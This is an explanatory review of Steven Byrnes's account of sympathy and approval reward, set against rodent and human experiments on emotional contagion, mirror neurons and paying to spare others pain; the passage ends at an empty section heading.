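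Byrnes has the impression that people's compassion and their desire to be liked vary fairly independently, which might seem surprising if sympathy and approval reward come from one circuit. Byrnes's explanation is that people differ in what sets off the circuit. Someone who hardly reacts to a voice in the distance but reacts strongly to eye contact will mostly learn to want approval. Byrnes tentatively suggests that the opposite happens in many autistic people, who may notice everyone around them but find eye contact so overwhelming that they avoid it.

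Byrnes used to think that people want approval from those they admire, but now thinks that the stakes matter more. A boss's approval can be thrilling even to someone who only mildly likes the boss. Byrnes's nine-year-old tried endlessly to impress his parents but barely cared about the admiration of a four-year-old who idolised him. In the comments on *6 reasons why "alignment-is-hard" discourse seems alien to human intuitions* (2025), Byrnes attributes sociopathy mainly to weak approval and sympathy reward, and is undecided about whether to give AI systems approval reward.

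### Five ways that sympathy can fail

*Social drives 1* lists five ways in which someone can suffer without triggering an observer's sympathy. For example, a commuter might walk past a homeless man on a freezing night without feeling sympathy for any of five reasons. The commuter may be looking at a phone and not thinking about the man. Or the commuter may see him but not viscerally register him as a person, perhaps because he is a shape under a blanket, so the social attention reflex doesn't fire. The commuter may regard him as an enemy, which makes *w* negative, or as unimportant, which brings *w* close to zero. Finally, the commuter may believe the man is warm enough. Here the circuit is working normally, but the welfare estimate is wrong.

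These failures can also be tempting. In the earlier example, the friend's welfare was −6 and *w* was 0.5, so thinking about her gave the listener a total of −3. Driving over would take 1 unit from the listener and raise the friend's welfare to −2, for a total of −1 + 0.5 × (−2) = −2, which is better than staying home and worrying. But if the listener can put her out of mind and watch a film, the total is 0, the highest of the three.

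Some people burn out from working with traumatised people, or stop seeing a friend who is always miserable. People can also convince themselves that someone isn't suffering, for instance by deciding that a homeless man is a fraud or is used to the cold. Byrnes thinks the real puzzle is why anyone pays attention to a suffering friend at all. Part of the proposed answer is approval reward, since people enjoy picturing themselves as compassionate and admired. Anxiety can also force attention back to the friend, and love and a general interest in other people may keep it there. So sympathy reward gives people a reason to help only if something else stops them from looking away.

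The circuit can also make the opposite mistake and respond to things that feel nothing, such as teddy bears. Byrnes believes this happened to Blake Lemoine, a Google engineer who tried to help the chatbot LaMDA. In principle, people should also be tempted to surround themselves with things that only seem happy, but Byrnes struggles to think of examples. Films whose characters are happy and successful from start to finish, for instance, are not very popular. Worry may have more influence. Someone who fears that insects are suffering on a huge scale may find it hard to stop thinking about it, whether or not insects feel anything.

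### Which parts are established

Byrnes calls the innate detectors and the short-term predictors "rock-solid" and feels "pretty good" about the control of attention and the reading of others' feelings. The circuit for compassion and spite is "much more new and speculative" and oversimplified at best.

These are one author's judgements, which other neuroscientists may not share. Marblestone's essay in Asterisk supports the broad division of the brain into a part that learns and a mostly hardwired part that supplies its goals and rewards. The preprint of *Neuroscience of human social instincts* draws on research into visual detection in the superior colliculus and learning in the amygdala, but the way it combines these findings is conjecture. Byrnes can only guess where in the hypothalamus the social attention reflex and the friend-or-enemy neurons might be. The predictor of feelings might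 be in the medial prefrontal cortex, the cingulate cortex, the insula or somewhere else.

The least certain part of this account is probably the step where concepts of feelings begin to respond to thoughts about someone else rather than to the observer's own body. Feldman, Bliss-Moreau and Lindquist point out in *The neurobiology of interoception and affect* that science lacks a mechanistic account of how signals from the body become feelings, even when those feelings are one's own.

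Byrnes has also changed the theory several times. *Spatial attention as a "tell" for empathetic simulation?* (2024) proposed that the brain could recognise a simulation of someone else from where attention was directed in space, an idea Byrnes now considers wrong. The May 2026 revision removed an example about learning rates that Byrnes considered partly incorrect. A month later, Byrnes advised people not to bother reading *Valence & Liking / Admiring* (2024), an earlier account of why people like and admire each other.

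### Experiments that could refute it

The most direct test Byrnes suggests is to find an innate detector, such as the one for faces, trace every area it sends signals to, and study those areas one at a time. If none of them briefly drew attention away from the body, that would be strong evidence against the theory. A complete wiring diagram of a mouse brain, which Byrnes thinks is feasible within years, would make the search much easier.

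The theory also implies that in the fraction of a second after an animal notices another, activity that normally follows its own bodily state should start to follow the other's apparent state, and the predictor should stop learning. If recordings showed that the predictor kept learning as usual, Byrnes's theory would no longer explain why concern for others lasts.

Behavioural experiments would probably settle less. Byrnes guesses that people with low arousal, such as thrill-seekers, care more about status relative to compassion than others do, but he hasn't checked and doesn't consider it a strong prediction. The reader who raised the case of the wounded soldier proposed recording people's smiling and frowning muscles while prompts alternately drew their attention to a rival's admirable and blameworthy sides. If people can't see someone as a friend and an enemy at once, the two sets of muscles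 should contract alternately.

Byrnes doubted that such a test would convince anyone, because experimenters can't tell what a person is thinking at each moment and either result would be easy to explain. For example, people with stage fright might look at the audience's eyes more than others do because eye contact causes the fright, or less because they are avoiding something that frightens them.

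That leaves experiments on neurons, which researchers can do far more easily in rodents than in people. But Byrnes found no evidence either way on whether rats will go out of their way to make a rat they hate suffer, rather than just threatening or attacking it. Rats might have only the half of the circuit that produces compassion.

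## Emotional contagion in rats and mice

Most of the evidence on emotional contagion in rodents comes from one simple type of experiment. Two animals sit in compartments separated by a transparent divider. One receives brief electric shocks through the floor. The other, the observer, gets no shocks but can see, hear and usually smell what is happening. Observers often freeze, which means they crouch and stop moving except to breathe. Rodents do this when they sense a threat and can't get away, so researchers use freezing as a measure of fear.

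### Observers that have had shocks themselves

Atsak, Orre and colleagues (2011), in *Experience Modulates Vicarious Freezing in Rats*, tested pairs of female cagemates. Two days before the test, some of the observers had received four shocks in a box with different lighting, walls and smell. Only these experienced observers froze significantly when their cagemate got shocks. In a control condition, the device made its usual noises, but a plastic sheet over the floor grid blocked the shocks. Experienced observers froze much less in that condition, so they were not simply afraid of the equipment.

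The observers also affected the animals they were watching. Shocked rats froze more beside an experienced observer than beside a naive one, although the shocks were the same.

One explanation is self-conditioning. A rat squeaks when it gets a shock, so it hears its own squeak while in pain and may come to find squeaks aversive, whichever rat makes them. This would be a very simple self-trained predictor. It would carry over to other rats because their squeaks sound alike, and it would not require any concept of what another rat feels.

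Packheiser, Soyman and colleagues (2023) found in *Audible pain squeaks can mediate emotional contagion across pre-exposed rats* that the timing of rats' squeaks suits this kind of learning. Rats squeaked at every one-second shock, and only while it lasted. When these rats later heard recordings of other rats' squeaks, they froze about 57% of the time, and rats that had never been shocked froze less. In an earlier experiment, rats that watched a live animal getting shocks froze about 70% of the time.

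The shocks might just have made the rats jumpy about any sound, an effect called sensitisation. To check, the experimenters played some rats scrambled squeaks with the same mix of frequencies but no structure over time. These rats froze about as much as those that heard real squeaks, which suggests sensitisation. But the rats that heard real squeaks made more 22 kHz distress calls, as expected under self-conditioning.

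Two further experiments tried to separate the explanations by causing pain without squeaking and playing recorded squeaks to some of the rats at the moment of pain. One used a heat laser that made rats pull their paws away silently, and the other used weak shocks. In both, rats that had heard the recordings reacted to squeaks later no more than rats that had not. However, neither the laser nor the weak shocks made the rats very afraid. A shock strong enough to teach lasting fear also makes a rat squeak, so Packheiser and colleagues suggest temporarily deafening rats during the shocks.

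The evidence for self-conditioning is better for the silence when another rat stops moving than for 22 kHz calls. Packheiser and colleagues describe an experiment in which rats that had frozen during their own earlier shocks froze again when they heard another rat stop moving. Rats that experimenters had prevented from freezing during the shocks did not react. Results for the 22 kHz calls conflict. Blocking rats' hearing during their own shocks weakened their later response to the calls, but surgery that stopped most rats from making the calls did not.

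### Mice with no history of shocks

Jeon, Kim and colleagues (2010), in *Observational fear learning involves affective pain system and Cav1.2 Ca2+ channels*, found that male mice that had never been shocked froze while watching another mouse get repeated shocks. The observers also learned to fear the chamber, since they froze when they went back to it alone the next day but did not freeze in an unfamiliar one.

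Having been shocked before therefore strengthens contagion in rodents but isn't always necessary for it. Atsak and colleagues suggest that their naive rats might also have frozen if the shocks had been stronger or more frequent. Packheiser and colleagues note that naive observers seem to rely mainly on sight, while experienced ones become more sensitive to sound. This fits Jeon's finding that an opaque divider greatly reduced freezing in naive mice. Their reaction could be partly innate, but even naive laboratory animals have been transported and handled, and may have learned from that what distress looks and sounds like.

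Jeon's mice froze more for siblings than for unrelated mice. They also froze more for a female mate than for an unrelated female, but only if the couple had lived together for at least ten weeks. This might mean that the coupling weight *w* is higher for familiar animals, or just that mice pay more attention to them. Packheiser and colleagues report that familiarity makes little difference in rats.

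Jeon and colleagues then used lidocaine, a local anaesthetic, to silence parts of the brain. Silencing the anterior cingulate cortex before the session made observers freeze much less, but it did not affect ordinary fear conditioning, in which a mouse is shocked itself. Silencing parts of the thalamus involved in the unpleasantness of pain also reduced observers' freezing, but silencing parts involved in its location and intensity did not. Deleting one type of calcium channel from the anterior cingulate reduced both observational fear and the mice's reactions to their own longer-lasting pain from injections of formalin or acetic acid.

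### Neurons that respond to both kinds of pain

*Emotional Mirror Neurons in the Rat's Anterior Cingulate Cortex* (Carrillo, Han and colleagues, 2019) tested whether the same neurons respond to an animal's own pain and to another's, using electrode recordings from 17 rats that had all received shocks earlier. Silencing a whole region can't answer that question. Human brain scans can't either, because each point in a scan pools the activity of a huge number of neurons.

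Each rat watched another rat get shocks. In separate sessions, the experimenters painfully heated the observer's paws or tail with a laser, and played a tone that it had learned to fear because the tone had accompanied its own shocks. They used a laser because shocking the observer would have disrupted the recordings.

The researchers could follow 84 neurons through all three sessions. Of these, 59 fired more when the other rat got a shock than when the shock went to an empty grid beside it. Many of the 59 also responded to something that happened to the observing rat itself.

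| What else the neuron responded to | Number of neurons |
|---|---|
| The observer's own pain, but not the feared tone | 25 |
| The feared tone, but not the observer's own pain | 11 |
| Both | 3 |
| Neither | 20 |

By chance, only about 3 of the 59 cells should have responded to the laser, but 28 did. Carrillo and colleagues call such cells emotional mirror neurons. Most of the 28 didn't respond to the tone, so they weren't responding to everything frightening. The laser didn't make rats squeak, so the cells can't just have been responding to squeaks in both sessions.

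Carrillo and colleagues also built a decoder, a formula that estimates the strength of a stimulus from a weighted sum of neurons' spike counts. They trained it only on sessions in which the observer watched another rat get a strong shock, a weak one or none. Without further training, the decoder could estimate the strength of the laser on the observer's own body, with a correlation of 0.66 between estimated and actual strength. This correlation came mainly from distinguishing the painful laser setting from two harmless ones.

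In the reverse direction, a decoder trained on the rat's own pain could not predict how strong another rat's shocks were (the correlation was 0.13, no better than chance). It succeeded only when the experimenters restricted it to 11 neurons that they already knew responded to both the rat's own pain and the other's shocks.

This asymmetry matters because a self-trained predictor has to work in the direction that failed, from the animal's own pain to another's. The result with 11 neurons suggests that such a predictor could work if it used the right cells, but a brain would have to find those cells without an experimenter to select them.

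To test whether the region affects behaviour, Carrillo and colleagues injected muscimol, a drug that silences neurons, into the anterior cingulate of 6 new rats and gave 8 others salt water. The muscimol rats froze much less when another rat was shocked, though still more than before the shocks began. Both groups froze equally at the feared tone. The region contributes to contagion but isn't needed for every kind of fear. Muscimol silences all the neurons within roughly a millimetre, so the experiment can't show that the mirror neurons in particular are responsible.

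The anterior cingulate may also be less specialised than these results suggest. Tang, Ko and colleagues (2005) found in *Pavlovian fear memory induced by activation in the anterior cingulate cortex* that injecting muscimol there blocked mice's memories of their own shocks, whereas lidocaine in Jeon's study left such memories intact. Tang's team also found that directly stimulating the region made mice freeze and left them with a lasting fear of the place and of a sound. This second result is more relevant to reward, because it shows that activity in the region can teach an animal to fear something, as a real shock would.

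### Newer work on the circuits

*Roles of mediodorsal thalamus in observational fear-related neural activity* describes evidence that contagion depends on a pathway from the anterior cingulate to the amygdala. Switching off this pathway while the other mouse was in distress reduced the observer's fear. *Social circuits and their dysfunction in autism spectrum disorder* links the spread of pain between animals to a different pathway, from the anterior cingulate to the nucleus accumbens.

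Kim, Choi and Shin (2025), in *The lateralized LC-NAergic system distinguishes vicarious versus direct fear in mice*, found that a pathway from the locus coeruleus to the anterior cingulate, in the right half of the brain, was crucial for fear caught from another mouse but not for fear of shocks the mouse received itself. That fits Byrnes's proposal, in which arousal driven by the locus coeruleus sets the strength of social reactions, though contagion might need this pathway simply because the observer has to pay attention.

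Caldarelli, Zucca and colleagues (2026), in *Pupillometry and brain-wide c-Fos mapping uncover multimodal mirror emotional contagion related networks*, measured mice's pupils, which widen with arousal. When another mouse got a shock to the tail, observers' pupils widened, more so for stronger shocks. The observers' running did not change, so measuring only movement would have missed the response.

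The same team mapped a protein that builds up in neurons after they are active. Shocked mice had more activity than control mice in 44 brain regions. Observers had more activity in those 44 regions and in 44 others. But as Caldarelli and colleagues point out, the method can't show whether the same neurons in one animal would respond to both experiences.

They also found that, across 32 mice, a mouse's threshold for reacting to shocks on its own tail was essentially unrelated to its threshold for reacting to shocks on another's. If mice judge others' pain by their own, as in simple versions of the self-trained predictor, we might expect those that react to weak shocks on their own tails also to react to weak shocks on another's. The result doesn't rule out a self-trained predictor, since mice may differ in how much they attend to one another, but it doesn't support one.

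Certain neurons in the dorsomedial prefrontal cortex of mice also seem to represent fear observed in others differently from fear learned first-hand. Silverstein and colleagues (2024) reported this in *A distinct cortical code for socially learned threat*, according to a summary by SINS, the Italian neuroscience society. Knowing whether it is the one getting hurt would presumably help an animal decide whether to run away.

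Oxytocin, a hormone involved in maternal care, has had opposite effects in different experiments. Keysers and Gazzola cite work in which it increased contagion. But *Divergent Effects of Peripheral vs. Central Oxytocin Administration on Observational Fear Behavior* (2026) reports that injecting oxytocin into the anterior insula of mice reduced observational fear. Males froze less, while females spent less time in the corners, so measuring only freezing could miss the effect in females.

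Byrnes's argument about unlearning predicts that contagion will fade with repetition if nothing maintains it. In Carrillo's rats, activity around the electrodes in response to another rat's shocks weakened between the first and last five trials, while the response to the rat's own pain did not. The pupil responses of Caldarelli's mice did not weaken either. Both experiments were probably too short to settle whether contagion fades.

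### Tickling

Rats can also catch playfulness. When a person tickles them, they make 50 kHz calls and leap in what researchers call "joy jumps". *Tickle contagion in the rat somatosensory cortex* (Kaufmann, Brecht and Ishiyama, 2022) found that rats also called when they watched another rat being tickled. Between bouts of tickling, the watching rats called and jumped after the other rat jumped. Sound and video recordings had little effect, and some rats slept while they played.

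The team recorded from the part of the observers' somatosensory cortex that responds to touch on the trunk. Neurons that responded strongly to tickling also tended to respond when the observer watched another rat being tickled. But many of them also responded when the experimenter made tickling movements with a hand in the empty compartment, so the observers may have been expecting to be tickled themselves.

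Kaufmann and colleagues think expectation can't explain all of the behaviour, because observers responded to the other rat's jumps when no hand was present. They accept that they can't tell whether the neurons' activity reflected mirroring or expectation. The same ambiguity affected the experiment in which rats' dopamine briefly rose when another rat got a sucrose pellet.

Mice may also take on each other's relief. In experiments that Heidt describes in *Mice Share Each Other's Pain and Fear*, mice took on a cagemate's pain, fear and relief from pain through distinct circuits.

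### Copying, alarm or fear for oneself

Keysers and Gazzola give good reasons to doubt that observers simply copy what they see. Copying should make the two animals freeze at nearly the same times, but their bouts of freezing don't line up. Observers also don't copy the jumps that shocks cause. If they can hide or escape, they do so even while the other animal is freezing. Jeon's observers also froze the next day, when there was no other animal to copy.

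Observers may also be alarmed by sudden movement or noise, whatever the other animal feels. Caldarelli and colleagues tested this with silent videos of a mouse getting a shock. Observers' pupils widened most when the video was the right way up, less when it was upside down, and least when it was scrambled but kept the same brightness, contrast and motion. The observers were therefore responding to something that looked like a mouse. Caldarelli and colleagues also argue that an observer's threshold was related to how readily the other mouse's pupils widened, but not to how readily it ran, though this argument is weaker because it rests on only 32 pairs.

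The possibility that squeaks act as a learned alarm signal is harder to rule out. If a rat has learned from its own shocks to associate squeaks with pain, a squeak might remind it of that pain and activate the same neurons, without the rat representing another's state. Carrillo's feared tone partly tests this, because the rats had also learned to fear it from their own shocks, yet it activated few of the neurons that responded to the laser. The test is only partial because the tone warns of pain to come, whereas a squeak happens during the pain. The tone session also took place a day later, when some neurons might have drifted away from the electrodes.

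Fear for oneself is perhaps the most plausible alternative explanation, and Jeon and colleagues acknowledge that their mice may just have felt threatened. Keysers and Gazzola think contagion evolved mainly to prepare the observer for danger. They cite an experiment that used light to reactivate neurons that had been active while an animal watched another get shocks. The animal behaved defensively even though it was now alone and had nobody to help.

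Some observations fit this explanation less well. Rodents tend to approach an upset animal over a calm one, so they can tell which of the two is in distress. Atsak's experienced observers spent more time on the side of their compartment nearest the shocked cagemate. But rodents might also move closer to find out about a threat.

Carrillo's rats froze unusually little during the recordings, probably because the setting no longer reminded them much of their own shocks. Their anterior cingulate still responded strongly when another rat was shocked, so the region's activity may reflect more than the observer's sense of its own danger. Carrillo and colleagues propose testing this by varying how closely the setting resembles the place where the observer was shocked. If the neural response shrinks as the resemblance decreases, it probably reflects the observer's sense of its own danger.

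### Why shared activity is not yet concern

Recording can show that a neuron becomes active when another animal is hurt, and silencing a region can show that an observer's reaction depends on it, but neither shows what the activity is for. According to an International Association for the Study of Pain commentary on Jeon's paper, the anterior cingulate is also important for detecting errors, so one could just as easily say that empathy uses the brain's error-detection system.

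Mirror-like activity in this region extends beyond emotion. Mou and Ji (2025), in *Observational activation of anterior cingulate cortical neurons coordinates hippocampal replay*, found that neurons there that were active when a rat ran a particular route through a maze became active again when it watched another rat run the same maze. This doesn't show that the watching rat cared what happened to the other one.

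The evidence that another animal's distress punishes an observer is stronger than the evidence that the observer is concerned for that animal. Jeon's observer mice learned to fear a place by watching another mouse get shocks, and Tang's experiment suggests that activity in the anterior cingulate can produce such learning. But an observer that finds squeaks unpleasant, or fears for itself, would learn the same fear. In the earlier formula, its own reward would drop even if *w* were zero.

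An observer that can only freeze behaves the same way under each of these possibilities. If it can do something about the situation, a frightened observer can get relief by moving away, whereas one with sympathy should also be willing to give something up to help. Carrillo and colleagues suggest testing whether silencing mirror neurons makes a rat less willing to help another. That requires a task in which the rat must sacrifice something to help, for example by giving up food to spare another rat a shock.

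## Choice experiments in which animals and people spare others harm

A choice with a price can show how much another's pain matters to the chooser compared with other things. Suppose a rat can get food by pressing a lever that also shocks its neighbour, or can get less food without the shock. By the earlier formula, it should spare the neighbour whenever

***w* × the harm it expects the shock to do > the reward it gives up**

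If each food pellet is worth 1 unit, and the rat will give up one pellet but not two, the left-hand side must be between 1 and 2. But a rat that keeps pressing the harmful lever may not care about its neighbour, or it may not have noticed that the shock hurts. The left-hand side is the product of *w* and how bad the chooser thinks the shock is, so to work out *w*, an experimenter also needs to know the second factor, which is much easier to find out from people.

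### Rats that abandon a favourite lever

Russell Church reported in 1959 that rats pressing a lever for food pressed less while another rat was being shocked. *The role of the prefrontal cortex in social interactions of animal models* counts this finding among the earliest evidence that rodents pick up each other's emotions. In 1964 Jules Masserman and colleagues reported that most of their rhesus monkeys would go hungry rather than pull a chain that brought food but shocked another monkey, and that one stopped pulling for 12 days.

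Hernandez-Lallement, Attah and colleagues (2020), in *Harm to Others Acts as a Negative Reinforcer in Rats*, gave rats a choice of two levers. Each delivered one sucrose pellet, but one lever took about twice as much force to press. Each rat had earlier received four shocks itself, because that experience strengthens contagion. The experimenters first noted which lever the rat preferred while its cagemate sat in the next compartment. Over the next three days, pressing the preferred lever also gave the cagemate a one-second shock.

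Of the 24 rats, 9 clearly switched, using the harmful lever 25% to 80% less than before. Most of the change came in the first session with shocks. The team then varied the set-up in other groups.

| Group | Rats that clearly switched |
|---|---|
| Preferred lever shocks a cagemate | 9 of 24 |
| No shocks | 1 of 14 |
| Cagemate gets shocks whichever lever the rat presses | 0 of 8 |
| Preferred lever shocks an unfamiliar rat | 2 of 12 |
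| As in the first group, but the chooser has never had a shock | 2 of 14 |
| Harmful lever pays two pellets, the other one | 3 of 7 |
| Harmful lever pays three pellets, the other one | 0 of 11 |

In the third group, the cagemates got the same series of shocks as the cagemates of rats that had switched, and they froze and called about as much. But the shocks came at times unrelated to the chooser's presses, and no rat switched. So a rat switches from its favourite lever only if it connects its cagemate's distress with what it has just done.

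The last two rows show roughly how much food rats would give up to spare a neighbour. Some gave up one pellet of two, but none reliably gave up two of three. These groups had only 7 and 11 rats, so the exact threshold is uncertain. When the victim was unfamiliar, only two rats clearly switched levers, but the group's average shift away from the harmful lever was similar to that of the main group.

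Most rats carried on shocking the other rat, although they were able to change levers. When the other lever later delivered three pellets, rats that had ignored the shocks moved to it as readily as the switchers did. How loudly the victim squeaked and how long it froze did not predict whether the chooser switched. In the first session with shocks, though, the switchers were slower than the other choosers to collect their food after shocking the other rat, and spent less time eating it. The switchers may have had a higher *w*, or may just have been more attentive to what was happening to the other rat.

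Another 21 rats had much longer training, until they used their favourite lever more than 80% of the time. As a group, these rats did not switch significantly when that lever began to shock their neighbour. A rat that keeps shocking its neighbour may therefore be acting out of habit rather than indifference.

A few rats stopped pressing altogether on some trials, as Masserman's monkeys had stopped pulling. One missed 32 of its 60 free choices and so lost 32 pellets. But the experiment doesn't show that rats will work harder for others, because about a quarter of them had preferred the stiffer lever to begin with, and some of these saved effort by sparing the neighbour.

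*Exploring rodent prosociality* (Charron, Talbot and Plamondon, 2025) describes a later replication by Hess and colleagues in which rats had to give up more to spare a neighbour. One lever gave the chooser food and shocked its neighbour, and the other did neither. Females tended to deliver more shocks than males, whereas Hernandez-Lallement's team had found no sex difference among 12 females and 12 males. Perhaps a difference appears only when sparing the neighbour means going without food, but the females might also have wanted the food more, which would affect their own reward and not *w*. Charron and colleagues think the task needs more replication before anyone relies on it.

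### Silencing the anterior cingulate

Hernandez-Lallement's team also injected muscimol into the anterior cingulate of 11 rats and salt water into that of 12 others. The muscimol rats moved away from the harmful lever significantly less than the others. Muscimol injected there also reduces contagion, so the result supports the idea that contagion makes harming a neighbour unpleasant.

The drug had no clear effect on how much the rats froze, how long they stayed near the divider or how quickly they collected food. Six of the muscimol rats could also switch levers for extra food and did not differ significantly from the controls, though six is too few to rule out a modest loss of flexibility. A bigger limitation is that the drug was active in every session, so the rats may have been less upset by the shocks, failed to learn which lever caused them, or learned this but not acted on it.

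Vázquez and colleagues review research that gives some reason to suspect that the anterior cingulate mainly directs attention. They had recorded from 139 neurons in this region in rats while either the rat or its neighbour received food, a shock or nothing. Some neurons distinguished between food and shocks, but those that fired more for a shock generally also fired more for food. Neurons might respond this way if they signal that something important is happening, but should not if they signal how bad it is. If so, silencing the region may have made the rats worse at noticing their neighbour's pain, which would lower the expected harm in the formula without changing *w*.

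### Dopamine when a rat spares its neighbour

The most direct evidence on the reward signal comes from the second experiment in *Rat behavior and dopamine release are modulated by conspecific distress*. The researchers measured dopamine in the nucleus accumbens, part of the ventral striatum, in nine rats that could press a lever for a sucrose pellet. A sound before each trial indicated whether pressing would also deliver a shock. On 75% of trials there was no shock, on 12.5% the shock went to the rat itself, and on 12.5% it went to a neighbouring rat. The rat had five seconds to press the lever or leave it alone.

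Rats pressed more slowly and less often when the press would shock their neighbour than when it was harmless. They held back even more when they would receive the shock themselves.

Dopamine followed the same order. It rose about as much when a rat held back to avoid its own shock as when it pressed for a harmless pellet, and rose significantly less when it held back to spare its neighbour. If we take dopamine as a measure of how much better things are going than expected, sparing the neighbour was worth something to these rats, but less than sparing themselves, which is roughly what a *w* between 0 and 1 would produce.

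We would also see this if a rat disliked hearing squeaks and was glad to have avoided them. And when rats did press and shock their neighbour, their dopamine on receiving the pellet didn't differ significantly from its level after a harmless press. Strong concern for the neighbour might have made the pellet less rewarding.

The paper's other experiment, in which a light showed which of two rats would get food, is harder to reconcile with sympathy. On some trials a shock came instead, which the rats could not prevent. When the neighbour got the shock, the watching rat's dopamine rose above its level on trials where nothing happened to either rat and on trials where the shock went to an empty compartment.

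The researchers think this is more likely to be relief than schadenfreude, because on these trials a shock to the neighbour meant that the watching rat had escaped one. But the light had already signalled this, and a shock to an empty compartment also meant that the watcher was safe, so they have to assume that the neighbour's reaction served as confirmation. They acknowledge that they can't rule out a response to the neighbour's shock itself. Recording in sessions where the watching rat is never at risk could test this. However, rats that have never been shocked show little contagion, so the experimenters would have to shock the rat first and then find a way to convince it that it was now safe.

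### What people will pay to spare a stranger

With people, experimenters can also measure how much money choosers will give up to reduce their own pain. Crockett, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2014), in *Harm to others outweighs harm to self in moral decision making*, asked people to choose between different amounts of money and different numbers of painful electric shocks. The chooser always received the money, but the shocks went either to the chooser or to an anonymous stranger. Most people gave up more money to reduce the stranger's pain than to reduce their own, a preference the researchers call hyperaltruism.

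Crockett, Siegel and colleagues (2015), in *Dissociable Effects of Serotonin and Dopamine on the Valuation of Harm*, repeated the task with drugs and reported the prices. They first adjusted the current for each person so that the shock was mildly painful. Each person then made 172 choices in private, knowing that a computer would pick one of them at the end and carry it out. The researchers fitted a model to the choices. Leaving out a further term for people's dislike of losses, it is

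**value of the more painful option = (1 − *κ*) × extra money − *κ* × extra shocks**

The number *κ* (kappa) measures harm aversion and lies between 0 and 1. Someone with a *κ* of 0 will accept any number of shocks for a little more money. A person values the two options equally when the money per extra shock equals *κ* / (1 − *κ*), so someone with a *κ* of 0.3 wants about 0.43 units of money for each extra shock. Each person has one *κ* for their own shocks and another for the stranger's. The model correctly predicted about 84% of choices.

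In one of the placebo groups, a shock to oneself was worth 35p and a shock to the stranger 44p. If people assume that the shock hurts the stranger as much as it hurts them, *w* is 44 / 35, or about 1.26.

Citalopram, an antidepressant that increases serotonin's effects, raised the two prices to 60p and 73p. Their ratio hardly changed (it was now 1.22), so the drug seems to have made people give more weight to pain, whoever felt it. It didn't change how sensitive people were to the shocks. People who took levodopa, which the brain turns into dopamine, no longer placed a significantly higher price on the stranger's pain than on their own, and over the whole experiment they chose about ten more shocks for the stranger than people on placebo did. That looks like a change in *w*. But the two drugs' effects on hyperaltruism did not differ significantly, so the contrast is suggestive at best.

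### Is a stranger's pain really worth more than one's own?

A *w* above 1 for an anonymous stranger is hard to believe, because few people spend more on strangers' dental care than on their own. A person who cares more about themselves than about the stranger could still produce a ratio of 1.26 in at least two ways.

Crockett's team suggests that people err on the side of caution because they are uncertain how much the shock hurts someone else. They know they can stand it themselves, but the stranger might find it intolerable. People did take longer to decide for the stranger, and those who slowed down most also tended to be the most hyperaltruistic. On this explanation, the surplus comes from the estimate of the stranger's welfare. Someone with a *w* of 0.9 who allows for the shock hurting the stranger 1.4 times as much would also pay 1.26 times as much to spare the stranger as to spare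 themselves.

The other possibility is that people are reluctant to profit from someone else's pain. *Social redistribution of pain and money* reports an experiment in which people divided shocks between themselves and someone else, but could not profit from the other person's shocks. Only 15 of 47 people kept more than half the shocks, whereas over half the people in Crockett's task were hyperaltruistic. This reluctance could explain the difference.

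In 2017 Crockett's group published a version of the task in which people chose while in a brain scanner. In people who were more reluctant to profit from hurting the stranger, the dorsal striatum, which responds to profit, responded less to money earned that way. Activity in part of the lateral prefrontal cortex tracked how blameworthy a harmful choice was. These results fit the idea that money is less rewarding when it is earned by harming someone. If so, the chooser will appear to have a large *w* in the formula even if their concern for the stranger is modest, because the harmful option brings them less reward of their own. The involvement of blame also suggests that some people were protecting their good opinion of themselves.

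Replications have mostly confirmed the basic effect but narrowed the conditions for it. Zhang, Ni and Li (2025), in *Oxytocin restores context-specific hyperaltruistic preference*, found it again in 80 people when the more painful option earned more money. In other trials both options lost money and the more painful one lost less, and people treated the stranger's pain and their own about equally. The stranger's shocks hurt just as much in both cases, so a fixed *w* cannot explain the change. A nasal spray of oxytocin restored the preference in the trials with losses. People who had taken it were also more likely to see the task as one of harming somebody, so how people describe the choice to themselves apparently matters a good deal.

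*Harm to self outweighs benefit to others in moral decision making* also replicates the preference, but reports that people were very unwilling to accept pain themselves for someone else's benefit. If *w* were really 1.26, they should have been glad to. *Prosocial Behavior Is Associated With Transdiagnostic Markers of Affective Sensitivity* replicates the preference online, with people choosing fewer shocks and less money in 46% of trials when the shocks were for a stranger and 37% when they were for themselves. However, the shocks and the money were imaginary, so people gave up nothing real by being generous.

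When people choose between their own pain and someone else's, they show less concern for people they are less close to. In *Social discounting of pain*, people chose whether they or somebody they knew should suffer. The worse pain was the chooser's in half the choices and the other person's in the rest. People assigned the pain to the other person in 40% of choices when that was the person closest to them, 50% for the fifth closest and 57% for the forty-fifth. So *w* seems to be above 1 for a spouse or best friend, near 1 for a handful of others and below 1 for an acquaintance. It would be odd if *w* rose again for a stranger, so we think the prices in Crockett's task are good evidence that people will pay to avoid hurting a stranger, but poor evidence of how large *w* is.

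### Opening a cagemate's restrainer

In the experiments so far, the chooser causes the harm, but in a test that Peggy Mason, Inbal Ben-Ami Bartal and Jean Decety published in 2011, the experimenters cause it. UChicago Medicine's *Anti-anxiety medication limits empathetic behavior in rats* describes how the experimenters shut one rat in a tube with a door that opens only from the outside, and let its cagemate roam around the tube. The free rats learned to open the door, and did so less often if the tube was empty or held a toy rat.

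*Why help others?* (Chen, Han and Yin, 2023) reviews this and similar experiments. In one, a rat could release another from a pool of water. It learned to do this faster over the sessions, but didn't do it when the other rat was on dry ground. Rats that had been in the water themselves learned sooner.

Experimenters have tried to measure how much an animal values rescuing another by offering it food as an alternative. According to Chen and colleagues, when one tube held a trapped cagemate and another held chocolate, most rats freed the cagemate first and then shared the chocolate. *Complex Housing, but Not Maternal Deprivation Affects Motivation* summarises the earlier research more cautiously, as showing that food and social rewards are about equally attractive. In its own experiment, rats had to work harder for each successive reward until they gave up, and they did more work for sucrose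 than to free a trapped cagemate.

Results in mice are mixed. *Alteration of empathy-related behaviors in two strains of mice* reports that females freed a trapped cagemate while most males did not, and that the males were more interested in tubes that were empty or held white chocolate. In an earlier experiment by another team, up to 70% of male mice opened the tube. The two teams used mice of different ages and slightly different strains.

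A free rat might open the door just because it wants company. Chen and colleagues describe an experiment that used a third compartment to test this. Pulling a chain let the soaked rat out of the water, but only into a dry area that the helper couldn't reach. Helpers still learned to pull the chain and got quicker at it, whereas they got slower when the water held a toy rat or no rat. Rats have also opened a restrainer when the trapped rat came out on the far side. Company is probably part of why rats open the door in the ordinary test, but it can't be the whole explanation.

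A drug that reduces anxiety made rats less likely to help a trapped rat. Mason's team concluded that a rat has to share the trapped rat's distress in order to help it. That seems right, but it leaves open whether the helper wants to relieve the other rat's distress or only its own. A calm rat has no distress of its own to relieve, so the drug should reduce helping even if rats help only to make themselves feel better.

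### Helping when it is easy to leave

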